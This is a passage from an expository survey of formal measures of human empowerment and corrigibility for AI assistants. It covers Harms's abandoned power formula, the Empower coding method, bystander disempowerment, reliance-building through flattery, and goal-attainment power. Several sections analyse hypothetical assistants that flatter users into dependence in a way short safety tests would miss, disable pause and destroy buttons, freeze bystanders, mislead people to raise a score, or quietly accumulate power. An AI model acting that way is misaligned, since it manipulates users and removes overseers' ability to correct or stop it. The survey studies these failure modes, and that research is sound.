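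Subtracting the baseline rewards ruin, but without the subtraction the formula no longer measures influence. Suppose a person expresses her wishes correctly 90% of the time, and a compromise scores 0.95 under both sets of values. Without the subtraction, an AI that obeys her scores 0.9, and one that imposes the compromise whatever she says scores 0.95. Under the original formula, which subtracts the baseline, obeying scores 0.4 and imposing the compromise scores zero, so the AI is rewarded for listening to her.

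Harms's other patch keeps a baseline but draws a third set of values, v\*. In the new baseline, the person's action comes from v′ and her other signals reflect v\*, so her action and signals no longer always match. The AI therefore gains nothing by waiting for a match before it does harm. The table compares all three formulas in the same small example, including the AI that grants wishes in a way the other side hates.

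| AI | Original formula | No baseline | Baseline with a third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Obeys only on a mismatch, otherwise ruins everything | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Obeys in the way the other values score −5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The third set of values makes obedience better than ruin in this case. But the formula keeps the minus sign, so the AI can still raise its score by making things worse for values that the principal doesn't hold. Harms also found the patched formula too complicated and doubted that it captured what power means.

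### Keeping the target without the formula

Harms concluded that people should discard the formula and keep it only as a cautionary tale. He wrote that the most important lesson was not to trust his mathematics. He found the flaw himself while working through a toy problem. None of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed it, though he added that few had examined the work closely.

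He still thought corrigibility was the best goal, but he became more pessimistic about reaching it. He had imagined developers correcting a nearly corrigible AI step by step, with its help. He now accepted that a small improvement in corrigibility might require a very different kind of mind, and that fixing the faults visible in tests might remove the warning signs but leave the danger. Jeremy Gillen, a former colleague who had challenged him on both points, argued the sceptical side in *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025). Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early enough attempt.

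In 2026 Harms began managing a fund for corrigibility research. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes that year and invited work on the risks of corrigibility as well as its promise. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) lists eight grants worth $132,000. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu received $20,000 to attempt a new formal definition based on observable evidence, such as records of people correcting an AI. Ian Kahn received $35,000 to build a test of corrigible behaviour and to train models with corrigibility as their only goal. Ben Saudek received $3,000 for a smaller training experiment. These projects may show whether corrigibility is a workable target without a formula like the one Harms abandoned.

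One reviewer of the essays saw little reason to care about the formula, since developers don't train today's models on anything like it. Harms himself had said in 2024 that he would rather train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. But the examples have to show what manipulation is, and the commenter who had raised the problem of values warned that they might mix several incompatible ideas of manipulation, so that an AI would generalise correctly only by luck. Harms agreed that the examples would have to start as a hodgepodge. He proposed choosing conservative, uncontroversial ones from familiar tasks, training the AI to be passive everywhere else, and gradually relaxing that restriction.

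## 2025 and 2026: language models, bystanders and reliance

Myers and his co-authors had tested effective empowerment only in grids and simulated kitchens. In 2025 several of them applied it to language models that help people write code. Ellis and colleagues address a common problem in which a programmer accepts a large block of suggested code, then spends her time repairing the one part where the assistant wrongly predicted what she wanted. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write what is predictable and then stop.

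### Where the assistant stops

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Empower takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and has a language model estimate how likely the following text was. It keeps the longest stretch for which

−log₂ π(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

where π is the probability of the whole stretch and η is a threshold. The assistant then learns to produce that stretch and hand over. In the simulated tests η was 0.32, so the stretch as a whole had to be at least 80% likely.

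Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30. The first four together are 89% likely, but all five are only 27% likely. The assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

The justification is that a person's effective empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of her action. If what she will type is predictable, she loses little influence by letting the assistant type it. Her effective empowerment usually equals that entropy, because later versions of the program still contain what she typed. It therefore depends on how uncertain her next word is rather than on what the word does to the program.

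Empower avoids one fault of effective empowerment, the incentive to make people less decisive. The assistant learns to imitate a fixed set of texts and gets no reward for changing how people behave.

### Names and decisions

Suppose the programmer has to name a variable. Almost any name would do, and ten are equally likely. Her choice carries 3.32 bits, far above the threshold, so the assistant stops and lets her type it. A few lines later she needs either "less than" or "less than or equal to", and the model gives the one she wants a probability of 90%. That is only 0.15 bits, so the assistant may fill it in, even though the wrong comparison could break the program.

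Some stopping points involve no decision. The threshold applies to the whole stretch, so if every token is 98% likely, the assistant stops after ten. The model that estimates the probabilities also isn't given the problem the programmer is solving, so it can assign a low probability to a step only because that information is missing.

Research on how language models write gives some support to the idea that a model's uncertainty indicates where it is making a decision. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls high-entropy tokens "forks" because they often send a model's reasoning in different directions. *EARL* (2025) found that in code describing computer chips, uncertainty is concentrated in the tokens that govern timing and conditions. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that although most tokens that serve planning have high entropy, fewer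 than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve planning, and most vary only in phrasing.

The most relevant evidence is an experiment with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). Highlighting the tokens that a model considered least likely helped them no more than highlighting nothing. When the tokens they were most likely to edit were highlighted, they worked faster and made more targeted changes. The study tested highlighting rather than stopping, but it suggests that records of what people change predict where human input is needed better than a model's uncertainty does. Empower was attractive partly because it doesn't need such records.

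Outside programming, predictable decisions are the greater worry. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents that recognise when a person would predictably take an action, and then take it for her. The hospital patient is 95% likely to agree to her operation, so her agreement carries 0.07 bits. That is well below the threshold, so an agent following this rule could consent on her behalf.

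### Simulated programmers and real ones

The method needs only human-written text, but in these experiments a language model wrote it. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 programming-contest questions, each with one attempted solution by a model that also simulated the programmer. In the test, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds. The table gives the share of 554 new problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other assistants. These others were untrained models and models trained on stretches of text of fixed or random length.

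| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first every time, though its smallest lead was within the margin of error. The abstract of the 2025 preprint reported an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the gains in the paper's tables average roughly 100%. Ellis and colleagues left the figure out of the abstract they published at the 2026 ICML conference. The comparison also didn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so it can't show how much of the success was due to having an assistant.

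Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. They also later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower (9.56 against 12.91).

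The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. Participants may simply have liked an assistant that suggested less, and the study had no comparison assistant that suggested equally little but stopped at arbitrary places. The study also measured preferences and keystrokes, not whether people solved more problems.

Ellis and colleagues also changed the threshold after a pilot, raising η from 0.32 to 4, so the assistant could write any stretch that was at least about 6% likely. At that setting, it would keep writing even when it had to choose among ten equally likely variable names. The assistant that people liked in the study therefore stopped much less readily at uncertain points than the one in the simulations.

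### What happens to everyone else

A coding assistant can help one programmer and break a colleague's work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which Claire Yang and her co-authors first presented as "When Empowerment Disempowers", studies this kind of harm to bystanders, the people affected by an assistant that serves someone else. It defines bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

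where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over the course of events, with later steps counting for less. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference assistant in the experiments acts at random.

Yang and her co-authors generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. A user and a bystander walk towards their own goals, with walls and boxes in their way, and get new goals when they arrive. One kind of assistant maximises the user's empowerment. The other tries to help the user reach her goal. The paper calls this second kind goal inference, although according to the appendix the assistant can observe the goal. Neither kind receives a reward for helping the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which each kind disempowered the bystander.

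| What the assistant can do | Maximises empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference with the two weaker assistants but a large difference with the two stronger ones, so the layout alone doesn't determine how much bystanders lose.

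The harm took several forms. In one layout, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move it. That counts as disempowerment only because the assistant was compared with one that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander, rather than with one that did nothing.

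When the assistants could freeze the bystander, their rates moved in opposite directions, though the fall from 31% to 27% could be due to chance. Yang and her co-authors suggest that a goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, because the bystander may step into the user's path and freezing prevents this. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment three steps ahead, assuming everyone else moves at random. That calculation already includes a wandering bystander, so the assistant gains little by freezing the real one.

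This restraint seems to depend on the assistant having a poor model of the bystander. Suppose a bystander wanders into a doorway half the time, and the user chooses equally often between going through and staying put. Her choice carries 0.31 bits of information about where she ends up. If the assistant freezes the bystander away from the doorway, her choice carries a full bit. An assistant that maximised her empowerment using a more accurate model of the bystander would therefore have a reason to freeze the bystander too.

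### Adding the bystander's score

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and her co-authors tested this joint objective on 110 further layouts, in which people needed a key to enter their goals. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest.

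When the assistant gave the user and the bystander equal weight, the user earned significantly less reward across the 106 layouts than with an assistant that served only her, while the bystander earned significantly more. Yang and her co-authors regard the right balance as an open moral question and had no principled way to choose other weights. Later work on goal-attainment power addresses how to add up scores fairly. The assistant also needs to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

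When an AI maximises the sum of several people's empowerment, inflating one person's influence can also come at another's expense. Suppose a hospital assistant can either give one patient the eight-colour lamp or let another decide about his own operation. The lamp adds more to the total, so the assistant installs it.

### An assistant that only gives advice

An assistant can weaken the control of the person it serves, even if it can only talk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) models how this might happen. Someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the route by herself.

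In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. On her own, she always picks the hard task. With an assistant, she follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Oberman treats ε as her reliance on the assistant, and the assistant's messages can change it.

The assistant has two main messages, both of which recommend the easy task. An ordinary answer earns the most approval and leaves her reliance as it is. A flattering message that encourages dependence earns slightly less approval, by an amount c, but raises her reliance:

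new ε = ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is the share of her remaining independence that one such message removes. The assistant's reward is her approval, which includes a bonus of α × ε. The bonus reflects the assumption that a person who already defers to the assistant questions its answers less and rates them higher.

Building reliance is therefore an investment. Starting from zero reliance, one flattering message costs c now and adds αη to the reward in every later round. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, those gains are worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total. The investment pays if

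γ > c/(αη + c).

With α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.909. An assistant less patient than that always gives the ordinary answer, while a more patient one with the same reward for approval starts by cultivating reliance.

The length of the relationship matters in the same way. If γ = 0.95 and her reliance returns to zero after each session, a flattering message at the start of a 15-round session produces 0.097 of extra approval, less than the 0.1 penalty for sending it. In a 16-round session it produces 0.102. The assistant's best policy is therefore to cultivate reliance only in the longer sessions, so a safety test made of short conversations would miss the behaviour.

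If the relationship has no end, the same assistant sends 64 flattering messages in a row, then stops because the user has too little independence left for more flattery to be worthwhile. By then her reliance is about 47%. If the assistant keeps recommending the easy task, she does the hard one only 53% of the time.

### Control that depends on the assistant

Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee for herself whatever the assistant says. In the example, her guarantee is worth 1 − ε per round. This guarantee falls as she comes to rely on the assistant, even if the assistant is kind. An assistant that always recommended the hard task would leave her results as good as before, but she could no longer guarantee them if its advice changed.

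Her empowerment can stay the same despite this loss. Suppose her reliance is 47% and the assistant always recommends what she has already decided to do. The outcome matches her decision every time, so her empowerment is a full bit, the same as without the assistant. If the assistant always recommended the easy task instead, her empowerment would fall to about 0.34 bits. As with the voice-controlled lights, the one-bit score is correct only as long as the assistant cooperates.

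Oberman has another reason for rejecting empowerment as a measure of what people lose. Empowerment is measured in bits, and a number of bits has no connection to what a person can still achieve by her own standards. His guarantee is tied to what she can achieve by those standards, but someone has to specify them, and they stay fixed in his calculations.

He also examines three safeguards. Checking her reliance once, before she starts using the assistant, guarantees little, because the assistant can raise it afterwards. A fixed limit on reliance protects part of her guarantee but can leave the assistant with an incentive to cultivate reliance up to the limit. Frequent resets remove that incentive if they come soon enough, but they also erase the memory that makes a long-term assistant useful. Neither limits nor resets undo harm that has already happened, such as the loss of a house she sold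 on the assistant's advice.

The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. It also leaves out skills that fade from lack of use, which a reset wouldn't restore. It assumes, rather than shows, that people give higher ratings to an assistant they rely on.

### Messages people send unchanged

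Data from real conversations bear on that assumption. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

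One conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for these distortions. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, typically because the AI confirmed what the user already suspected. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

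Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no clear case of a distorted value judgment. These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The study covers only one company's service, and they warn against treating the rates as precise.

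In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of positive ratings than average. This fits Oberman's assumption about approval, but it doesn't show that relying on an assistant makes people rate it more highly. Conversations with signs of distorted actions got a smaller share of positive ratings than average, since many of those users had already expressed regret.

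Some of these users had asked the AI what to write to a partner, a relative or someone they were dating, and sent its words with few or no changes. Afterwards they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

A measure of how actions affect outcomes does not fall here. Suppose a woman asks a language model for four drafts of a message to her sister, is equally likely to choose any of them, and sends her choice unchanged. Each draft would lead to a different conversation, so she has 2 bits of influence over what happens next, the same as if she had written all four herself. The connection between her values and her action has weakened, but empowerment measures only how much her choice of action can affect what follows. Harms's formula for power would at least be sensitive to this change, because it depends on whether her action would have been different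 if her values had been.

The definition Sharma and colleagues use has the opposite gap. It deliberately leaves out how much a person can do, so even a prisoner can count as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. By this definition, a bystander whom an assistant has frozen in place isn't disempowered if he knows exactly what is happening and still wants to reach the other side of the grid.

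## 2025 and 2026: counting the goals a person could reach

Another way to measure a person's influence is to list many goals she might have, estimate how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried, and add up the results. We can call this measure goal-attainment power. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed an assistant that uses this measure. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived most of the formula from axioms.

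### From chances to bits

A goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, such as all the states in which the window is open. A person's capability C(s, g) for a goal g is 1 if the goal already holds in the situation s, and 0 if events have ended without it. Otherwise,

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. This makes C the probability that she would reach the goal if she tried, reduced a little for every step it takes. If γ is 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.97. The assistant doesn't try to guess which goal she has, but it does need a model of how she would pursue each one, including the mistakes she would make.

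Her power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

summed over all the candidate goals, with ζ greater than 1. If she can reach k goals with certainty and no others, she has log₂ k bits. The exponent matters when success is uncertain. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses, and the four possible results are four different goals. She can reach each goal with probability ½, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0 bits. The table ignores the discount and compares this case with some others.

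| Situation | Channel capacity | Power with ζ = 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses between two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She chooses between two coin tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The same thing happens whatever she does | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One of four things happens at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | −2 bits |

(The 2026 version also counts a goal that her present situation already satisfies, which keeps the total from falling below zero. The table leaves that goal out.)

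The axioms for capability require, among other things, that it depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that its value now depend only on its possible values one step later. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

The axioms for power determine much more. If only the number of goals at each level of capability matters, and unreachable goals add nothing, power must depend on a sum with one term per goal, given standard conditions on continuity and independence. Under another axiom, power rises when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so each term must grow faster than capability. If discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which of two situations ranks higher, each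 term must be capability, C, raised to a fixed exponent. The logarithm comes from requiring that power, measured in bits, add across two unconnected parts of a person's life.

No axiom fixes the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical, with full control over k outcomes giving log₂ k bits and pure chance among them giving −log₂ k bits.

### Which goals count

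The axiom that only the number of goals matters can lead the hospital patient's assistant to give her control of an eight-colour lamp instead of her operation. If the only candidate goals are that the operation goes ahead and that it doesn't, control of the operation gives her 1 bit and control of the lamp gives her none, however many colours it has. But if every combination of operation and colour is a candidate goal, the lamp gives her 3 bits and the operation 1, the same as with empowerment. With ζ = 2, even a lamp that shows a wrong colour a third of the time would give her 1.83 bits, so the preference for reliability doesn't correct the choice.

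A comparison with channel capacity shows more generally that counting goals instead of outcomes doesn't by itself reduce inflated influence. Heitzig and Potham consider a single choice by a person who never makes mistakes, and treat every end state as a separate goal. With ζ = 1, her goal-attainment power is then at least as large as her empowerment, measured as channel capacity. For example, a two-way switch that does the opposite of what she asked one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits, but it gives her log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, of power. Any improvement therefore has to come from leaving trivial goals off the list, modelling her mistakes, or giving extra weight to reliability.

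Someone therefore has to choose the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham hope that designers can derive it from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without data on any individual. They also warn that the list could distort the results if some goals appear in many more variations than others, or are much broader. As an alternative, they suggest making every state a candidate goal. This removes the designer's discretion, but all eight colours of the lamp then count as goals again.

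Broad goals cause a different problem. One state can satisfy many of them at once, and the formula doesn't account for who brought that state about. If an assistant arranges a woman's day so that it satisfies ten compatible goals whatever she does, the formula gives her log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of power, even though she has no influence over which goals are met. The 2025 version suggests avoiding this overlap by defining goals so that each course of events satisfies exactly one, but the 2026 axioms don't require this.

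Economists had a similar dispute about how to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that counting options is the only way to rank sets of them that satisfies three plausible axioms. One of these axioms, as van Hees explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, is that any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result naive. Sen objected that a choice among three dreadful options gives someone less freedom than a choice among three good ones, and suggested taking the person's preferences into account too. But *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that this can make ties between sets inconsistent (A ties with B and B ties with C, but A ranks above C) unless the person's own preferences already favour sets that offer more freedom. The complaint about the lamp is a version of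 Sen's objection. Goal-attainment power is open to it too, although it builds on his work, because its formula is the logarithm of a count when every goal is either certain or impossible.

Heitzig and Potham mention giving plausible goals more weight, or letting the assistant gradually learn which goals a person has. Suppose the candidate goals are the two outcomes of the operation, each with weight w, and the eight colours, each with weight 1. Control of the operation, with the lamp stuck on one colour, scores 2w + 1 inside the logarithm. Control of the lamp scores w + 8, so the assistant chooses the operation if w is above 7. This works only because somebody has judged how much more an operation matters than a colour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since proved how far influence and goal attainment can diverge, and they are studying how an assistant might game the choice of goals.

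### Menus, confirmations and labelled buttons

The model of human error makes a clearer difference. Suppose an assistant can offer a woman any number of options, each of which achieves a different goal. Capacity always rises with the number of options, so an assistant that maximises it would make the menu as long as possible. Heitzig and Potham assume that she sometimes picks wrongly, and that among k options she finds the one she wants with probability

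e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where a higher β means more reliable choices. Her power is then highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options.

| Options | Chance that she gets what she wants | Goal-attainment power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

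The assistant stops well short of a hundred options, but the best menu by this measure still gives her the wrong thing nearly half the time. The same is true for other values of β, as long as she chooses fairly reliably, because her chance of success at the best menu length is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is one half when ζ = 2. To keep her success rate near 90%, ζ would have to be about 10, and the assistant would then offer her two options.

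Mistakes also give the assistant a reason to check before it acts. Suppose the woman wants it to do either A or B and slips 10% of the time. It can act on her first order, or commit to acting only after she has confirmed the order a set number of times. If she fails to confirm, she starts again. With a discount of 0.99 per step, her capability is 0.891 if the assistant acts at once, 0.964 if she confirms once, and 0.958 if she confirms twice. One confirmation is therefore best, and it reduces the share of orders that end in the wrong action from 10% to about 1.2%.

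In the 2025 preprint, the assistant asks twice because the formula doesn't discount the first round of waiting. Both versions assume that the assistant cares only about the person's power at that moment. If it also cares about her later power, it has a reason to ask more often, since she keeps the choice for as long as it delays. The discount limits this, and Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to obey eventually because she couldn't reach her goal otherwise.

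They argue that an assistant maximising empowerment would never ask, because capacity does not account for her mistakes. That is true if the model defines her action as pressing a button. If it defines her action as the decision to press, a slip is noise in the channel and capacity does account for it, as with the woman whose hand shook when she reached for the tap.

The new measure deals best with influence that a person doesn't know how to use. In Heitzig and Potham's example, an assistant can do A or B, and a woman has two buttons. If the assistant does A whatever she presses, she can reach one of her two possible goals, so her power is 0 bits. If it secretly plans to do A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, the buttons have a capacity of 1 bit. But she can only guess which to press, so her capability for each goal is ½ and her power with ζ = 2 is −1 bit,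 which is lower than if the buttons did nothing. If the assistant labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, her power rises to almost 1 bit, provided she rarely presses the wrong one.

The same reasoning applies to the man whose movements decide the fate of the universe through an encrypting box. He can't aim at any particular fate, so his power is no greater than if the outcome were random. An assistant would also reduce a patient's power by secretly making her medicine depend on which cup she picks up. If the two candidate goals are getting the medicine and going without it, her power falls from 0 bits to −1.

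These results depend on how the assistant models people. In the 2025 version, it assumes that a person expects it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this to give the assistant a reason to make commitments, and don't claim that people think this way. The 2026 version weakens the assumption. If a person never makes mistakes and thinks that the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out, the assistant never loses by committing in advance to the plan it would have followed anyway, and usually gains. Similar reasoning leads it to follow social norms. For example, it drives on the right where people do, because they expect others to, and a collision would leave them with less power.

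Most of these predictions come from small models solved on paper. The 2025 preprint also includes one simulation, in which a locked door blocks a person's way on a small grid and every open cell is a candidate goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without having to guess where the person wanted to go. But the test has the same limits as the 2020 block-pushing tests, and the preprint includes no empowerment maximiser on the same grid for comparison.

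### Several people over time

For a group, Heitzig and Potham propose

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is each person's power and the sum covers everyone. The larger ξ is, the more the formula protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, nothing the assistant gives one of them can make up for taking the other's last bit. If a resource buys the same number of bits for everyone, the assistant divides it equally.

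This protection weakens as the group grows. With ξ = 1, taking one person's last bit is worthwhile if it raises two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each. To rule out such trades when a million others could gain, ξ would have to be about 20.

The formula also doesn't always stop the assistant from choosing a lamp for one patient over a say for another in his own operation. If neither patient has any power yet, the colours count as goals, and ξ is 1, the sum is 1.125 with the lamp and 1.5 with the say over the operation. A smaller sum means more power for the group, so the assistant installs the lamp. If the first patient already has 1 bit of power, the sum is 1.0625 with the lamp and 1 with the say, so the assistant gives the second patient his say.

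In the simplest version, the assistant adds up power over time by giving each moment a penalty of 2^(−ηP), where P is people's power at that moment. It discounts later moments and tries to keep the total low. A moment when people have very little power therefore counts heavily, and a larger η makes it count more. The formula gives no penalty for time after the model ends, as though everyone were all-powerful from then on.

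That matters in the landing game. Suppose a pilot has 3 bits of power in the air and none on the ground, η and ξ are 1, and the discount is 0.99. Hovering indefinitely carries a total penalty of 12.5. If the model continues after landing, staying on the ground carries a penalty of 100, so the assistant hovers, as the 2020 copilot did. If the model stops when the craft touches the ground, the penalty is only 1, so the assistant prefers to end the flight at once, whether by landing or by crashing. Designers would have to make sure that the assistant can't lower its penalty by making the model stop.

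Heitzig and Potham don't want the assistant to maximise the score, since the score almost certainly misses some aspects of power. Their assistant chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term score in bits and β controls how strongly it favours higher-scoring actions. With β = 5, the value from their simulation, it is 32 times as likely to choose the best action as one that scores one bit lower.

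This kind of soft maximisation makes the assistant less likely to exploit an error in the formula, but more likely to choose a worse action by chance. If one action is best and a thousand others are each one bit worse, the assistant takes one of the worse actions about 97% of the time. In one of the 2025 examples, some of the switches it can operate would destroy the world, and it has some chance of choosing one of them.

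### Buttons the assistant would disable

Heitzig and Potham expect corrigibility to follow from their objective without being added separately. Their analysis only partly supports this. They imagine an assistant with a pause button and a destroy button, both of which it can disable. The candidate goals include pausing and destroying the assistant, so each working button adds a little to a person's power. But the person can do less while the assistant is paused, and destroying it means losing its help permanently.

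Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the assistant's help and 90 without it, and the discount factor is 0.99. If she would press the destroy button on one step in a thousand, the assistant disables it, but it leaves the pause button working if she would press it on fewer than about one step in eleven.

A more useful assistant lets her stop it in fewer cases. If she could reach only 40 goals without the assistant, the formulas in the 2026 proof have it disable the pause button as well, even if she would use the button at just one step in a hundred. The assistant lets her stop it only if she is unlikely to do so or would lose little by doing so. This violates Soares and colleagues' requirement that a corrigible system tolerate its programmers' attempts to turn it off. The cause is the same as with the lamp. Destroying the assistant counts as just one goal among about a hundred, however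 good her reasons.

The 2025 preprint gives a similar result for a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. If she can reach about 100 goals while awake, the assistant gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. Most people would welcome that caution, but the calculation would be the same for someone who had thought carefully about how she wanted her life to end, the hardest case in the argument over Cannell's essay.

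An assistant can also gain power faster than the person it serves. In Heitzig and Potham's example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls a different aspect of the world. Suppose each box holds ten switches, four with labels that people can read and six with labels that only the assistant can read. It gives the person the four that people can read and moves on, because handing over the rest would take time and wouldn't help anyone. After ten boxes, the person has 40 switches and the assistant has 60. If the next box opens only when someone has flipped the remaining switches in the last one, the assistant flips them. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem, since the person's power grows too. It would become a problem if the assistant's aims later changed.

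The assistant may also have a reason to deceive people. Suppose two colleagues can each insist on their own plan or give way. The table shows how likely each is to get what they want.

| What they do | First colleague | Second colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The first insists, the second gives way | 1 | 1/3 |
| The first gives way, the second insists | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both give way | 3/4 | 3/4 |

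Each colleague does better by giving way if the other will insist, and by insisting if the other will give way. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one insists and the other gives way. But if the assistant convinces each that the other will insist, both give way. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum over the two colleagues then falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the assistant does better by misleading them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better outcome might justify the deception, but they also propose a penalty for leaving people with false beliefs about one another.

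### Planning to fail

An assistant that increases someone's power may leave her helpless if it stops working. Heitzig and Potham propose that the assistant should plan as though this might happen at any step. Suppose an assistant can give a woman either wall switches that turn the lights on and off, or voice control with sixteen levels of brightness, which needs the assistant to work. Each level is a candidate goal. Voice control gives her 4 bits while the assistant works and none after it fails, and the switches give her 1 bit either way. With η and ξ equal to 1 and a discount of 0.99, the total penalties are as follows.

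| Assumed chance of failure at each step | Voice control | Wall switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 37.3 | 50 |
| 1% | 52.9 | 50 |

The assistant installs voice control if it expects to keep working, and wall switches if it assumes a 1% chance of failure at each step. Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming a failure rate above 1 minus the discount factor, which is also 1% here. At about that rate, the time after a failure counts for half of the discounted future. The real rate may be far lower, in which case the assistant would be planning on a deliberately false assumption. It would also neglect useful projects that need it to keep working for a long time.

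Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the assistant should plan for the possibility of becoming corrupted and trying to minimise people's power. It would reverse the sign of the score from the moment of corruption, so anything a hostile version of itself could use against people would count against its plan. A working destroy button might then be worth much more than one goal in a hundred, because a person could use it against the corrupted assistant. They haven't worked out whether this would make the assistant leave the button alone.

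## November 2026: proofs that influence and getting what you want come apart

Heitzig and Potham had compared goal-attainment power with empowerment only for a single choice. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, connected the two measures over any number of steps using goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. If a woman has one of four equally likely goals and one can always tell which from the events, goal revelation is 2 bits. If the same things happen whatever she wants, it is zero.

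### Four quantities in order

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E.

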